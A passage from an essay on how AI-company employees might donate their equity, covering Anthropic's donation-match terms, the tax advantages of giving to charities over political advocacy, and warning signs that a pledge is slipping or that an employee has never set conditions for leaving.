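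Staff at Google DeepMind can donate more easily because they receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which trade on the stock market. Once the shares vest, staff can usually sell them or give them away. Google also matches staff gifts to charity. The match is company money, which can create a problem for a group that takes money from individuals but not from AI companies. A forum user once asked whether METR should refuse the match.

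### What a match adds

Anthropic offered early employees an unusually generous match. For each share they pledged to charity, the company promised three more, on up to half of their equity. Those employees kept their terms, but for people who joined after about mid-2024, the company matches pledges one to one, on up to a quarter of their equity. The plan documents filed for the listing still show both ratios, and Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part.

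Suppose that $200,000 of the engineer's yearly pay is equity, and she pledges as much as the company will match.

| | Early terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Her gift | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Company's match | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Charities receive | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Equity she keeps | $100,000 | $150,000 |

As a new employee, she would get the later terms, though she may hear about much better ones from colleagues whose shares qualify for the old 3-to-1 match. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must be on the old terms.

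If she counts the match in full, $21,000 of her own shares is enough to cover the $42,000 break-even donation. But the runner-up for the job could have claimed a match too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he would have pledged as much, and a 50% chance that his pledge would have gone to AI safety. Then, on average, a quarter of the $50,000 match would have gone to AI safety without her, so she should count only $37,500 of it. The match also comes at the expense of other shareholders, some of whom would have given part of that money to AI safety, though probably only a few thousand dollars.

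### Why a match draws money away from politics

The match applies only to gifts to charities. US law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby, so an employee who wants her gift matched cannot give it to political campaigns or to groups that mainly lobby, though some donors think money does the most good there.

Tax rules and company matching also favour charities. If the engineer gives $50,000 of shares to a charity and the company matches it, the charity gets $100,000. At a tax rate of 35%, the deduction saves her $17,500, so the gift costs her $32,500. For the same cost, she could give a political advocacy group only $32,500, because that gift would get no match or deduction. Each dollar the group receives would have to do about three times as much good as each dollar the charity receives, or about six times for an early employee with the 3-to-1 match.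 Gifts to candidates are even less favourable if she has to sell shares first, because she must pay tax on any gain. She can avoid that tax by giving shares directly to an advocacy group.

Each donor may be right to take the match, but together they could leave political work short of money. The appeal for advocacy predicted that Anthropic money would go overwhelmingly to technical research. Donors could avoid this by using the match for charities that do governance research or the limited lobbying the law allows. Once the engineer has pledged a quarter of her equity, further gifts to charity earn no match. Charity's advantage then falls from about 3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, which makes political giving much more competitive.

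### Signs that the plan is failing

Postponed gifts are the easiest sign to notice and to explain away. In the discussion of Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, someone was disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the money from an earlier share sale. An employee who helps colleagues plan their donations replied that many had used it to exercise their stock options, because the tax rules could let them give far more later. A reader answered that being a rich philanthropist is pointless "if the world gets destroyed before you deploy your resources".

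A donor can sensibly wait to give, but she should set a date in advance and keep to it. She should also work out how much more she would have to give later to do as much good. If the field's budget grows 1.6-fold a year, a $42,000 gift postponed for two years has to grow to about $108,000. Rich donors' record of giving their money away is not encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

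Another sign is a pledge that keeps changing. The engineer's "half my pay" might become half of her pay after tax, and then half of what is left after the mortgage. She may have good reasons to revise the percentage, for instance if she learns that she is easier to replace than she thought. But new information should sometimes raise it, and if every revision lowers it, she is probably looking for reasons to keep the money. A fair rule might be that she can lower the rate on future pay, but never on money she has already earned. Anthropic did something similar when it cut its donation match for new staff but kept the old terms for people who had already joined.

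If she has donated for three years and never funded anyone who publicly disagreed with her employer, she has probably drifted back into making the same bet with her donations as with her job.

The most serious sign is that she has never decided what would make her leave. Karnofsky was asked in an interview when he would halt development if he ran an AI company. He said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases he would ask what a pause could achieve. He said the decision wouldn't depend on a particular level of ability, and he didn't think he could draw a line in advance. That may be reasonable for someone whose decision could affect the whole industry. An employee's resignation changes much less, so she can use simpler conditions. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model that has failed its own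 safety tests, if it abandons a promise that persuaded her to join, or if she has not made the year's donation by a certain date.

Anthropic's revised safety policy shows why she should write the conditions down early. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, critics said the revision dropped what many had understood as a commitment to pause development if the risks became too great. An employee who had named that commitment as a condition for staying would have had to decide in February whether to resign. Without a written condition, she could have accepted the new policy as her colleagues did and kept donating.
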